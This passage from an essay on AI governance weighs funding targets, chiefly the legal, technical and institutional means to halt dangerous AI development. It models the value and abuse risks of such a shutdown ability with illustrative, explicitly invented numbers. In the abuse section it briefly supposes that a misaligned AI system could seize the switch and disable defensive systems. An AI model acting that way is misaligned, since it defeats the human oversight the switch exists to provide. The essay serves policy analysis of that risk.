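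The evidence from voters is mixed. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the news site Transformer judged that AI decided few races in the November midterms outside some local contests and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, while those backed by the AI industry did poorly. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need the president's signature.

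Concern about AI risk seems to matter most when it can lead to a particular decision. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that evidence that convinces some people doesn't convince others, and suggests finding out which kinds matter to which decision-makers. A funder could pay for that research, and then for briefings that present the evidence and tell officials what they could do about the danger. Broad publicity is a weaker target, because it adds to concern that already exists and the funder has little control over what people conclude from it.

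### The ability to stop

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours an eventual worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, but its main request is that humanity keep the option. It proposes an "Off Switch", by which it means the technical, legal and institutional means to halt such development when a legitimate authority decides to. In practice this would require several things:

- Inspectors know where the large collections of AI chips are and can check what people use them for.
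- Officials have legal power to order a shutdown, and a clear chain of command for doing so.
- Governments agree on what would trigger different responses, from shutting down one system to a moratorium lasting decades.
- Countries have ways to check one another and respond to violations.

The first version could cover a single country. One of the document's open questions is whether an American president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under which laws. A small charity could pay lawyers to answer that.

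#### Why the option has a clearer sign

Let *h* be the chance that alignment is hard, *G* the gain from stopping if it is, and *L* the loss from stopping if it isn't. Stopping now is worth

*hG* − (1 − *h*)*L*.

A government that can stop later will have more evidence, but it may still miss a fraction *m* of the cases in which it should stop, and stop wrongly in a fraction *f* of the others. If *A* is the expected harm from abuse, the ability is worth

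*h*(1 − *m*)*G* − (1 − *h*)*fL* − *A*.

The table takes *G* as 10 percentage points, *L* as 5, *m* as 40% and *f* as 10%. All of these figures are invented.

| Chance that alignment is hard | Stop now | Ability to stop, no abuse | Ability to stop, abuse costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.5 | +0.15 | −0.85 |
| 30% | −0.5 | +1.45 | +0.45 |
| 60% | +4.0 | +3.4 | +2.4 |

Someone in the first row and someone in the last disagree strongly about stopping now, but both would benefit from having the ability to stop if it weren't abused. It is easier to tell whether having the ability is good or bad than whether using it is, because its holder can decline to use it when the case for stopping is weak. This advantage disappears if the holder can't judge how strong the case is. If *f* rose to 50%, the ability would be harmful in the first row even without abuse.

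The person in the last row would still rather stop now, since a government that waits may act too late. The option to stop could also disappear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that chips are easy to monitor today because dangerous training needs so many of them and few companies make them. Better algorithms could reduce the number needed, more countries could learn to make chips, and capable models could spread too widely for anyone to shut down.

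#### How someone could abuse it

The last column shows why abuse should be taken seriously. It corresponds, for example, to a 5% chance that somebody uses the switch to seize lasting power, with a loss of 20 points if that happens. An official able to shut down any AI project could spare a favoured company and close its rivals. Hackers or a misaligned AI system might also get control of the switch and turn off the systems that people rely on for defence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates its preferred plan as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for permanent bad government.

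Its reply is that many countries should control the switch together, under a treaty that binds them all equally, and that this would be much safer than a halt that one country imposes after winning the race. Requiring more people to agree makes abuse harder but can also block a justified shutdown. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of joining in an abuse and an 80% chance of approving a justified shutdown, independently of the others. If any three can act, the chance of abuse is about 0.9%, and a justified shutdown goes ahead 94% of the time. If all five must agree, abuse is almost impossible, but two thirds of justified shutdowns fail. Five keyholders appointed by one president would not be independent, so they would give much less protection.

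A switch could also make governments complacent, since an official who believes stopping is easy may let development get closer to danger. Regular drills would help by showing how long a shutdown really takes.

The ability to stop is a good target for a small funder if the work starts with legal studies, drills and rules about who can order a stop. These are cheap and make abuse less likely. Large-scale monitoring is more powerful and more dangerous, so the rules that restrain it should come first. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the hardest part is persuading the people in power to create this ability at all.

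### What the stronger targets share

The most promising versions of these four targets are useful whether alignment proves easy or hard. They also leave the most disputed decisions, such as whether to halt AI development, to people who will have better evidence. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". A tested safety method or a shutdown procedure can also shape what people do in a crisis, if somebody has prepared it in time.

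The value of reaching one target also depends on the others. A government can't halt a model that thieves have already spread around the world, and it won't try to unless its officials recognise the danger. Suppose a justified halt succeeds only if the weights are secure, officials recognise the danger and somebody has the authority to act, with independent probabilities of 80%, 60% and 30%. The chance of success is then 14.4%. Raising the probability of security by ten percentage points would add 1.8 points to that chance, while the same increase would add 2.4 points for recognition and 4.8 for authority. If the costs are similar, the funder should therefore work on the condition with the lowest probability.
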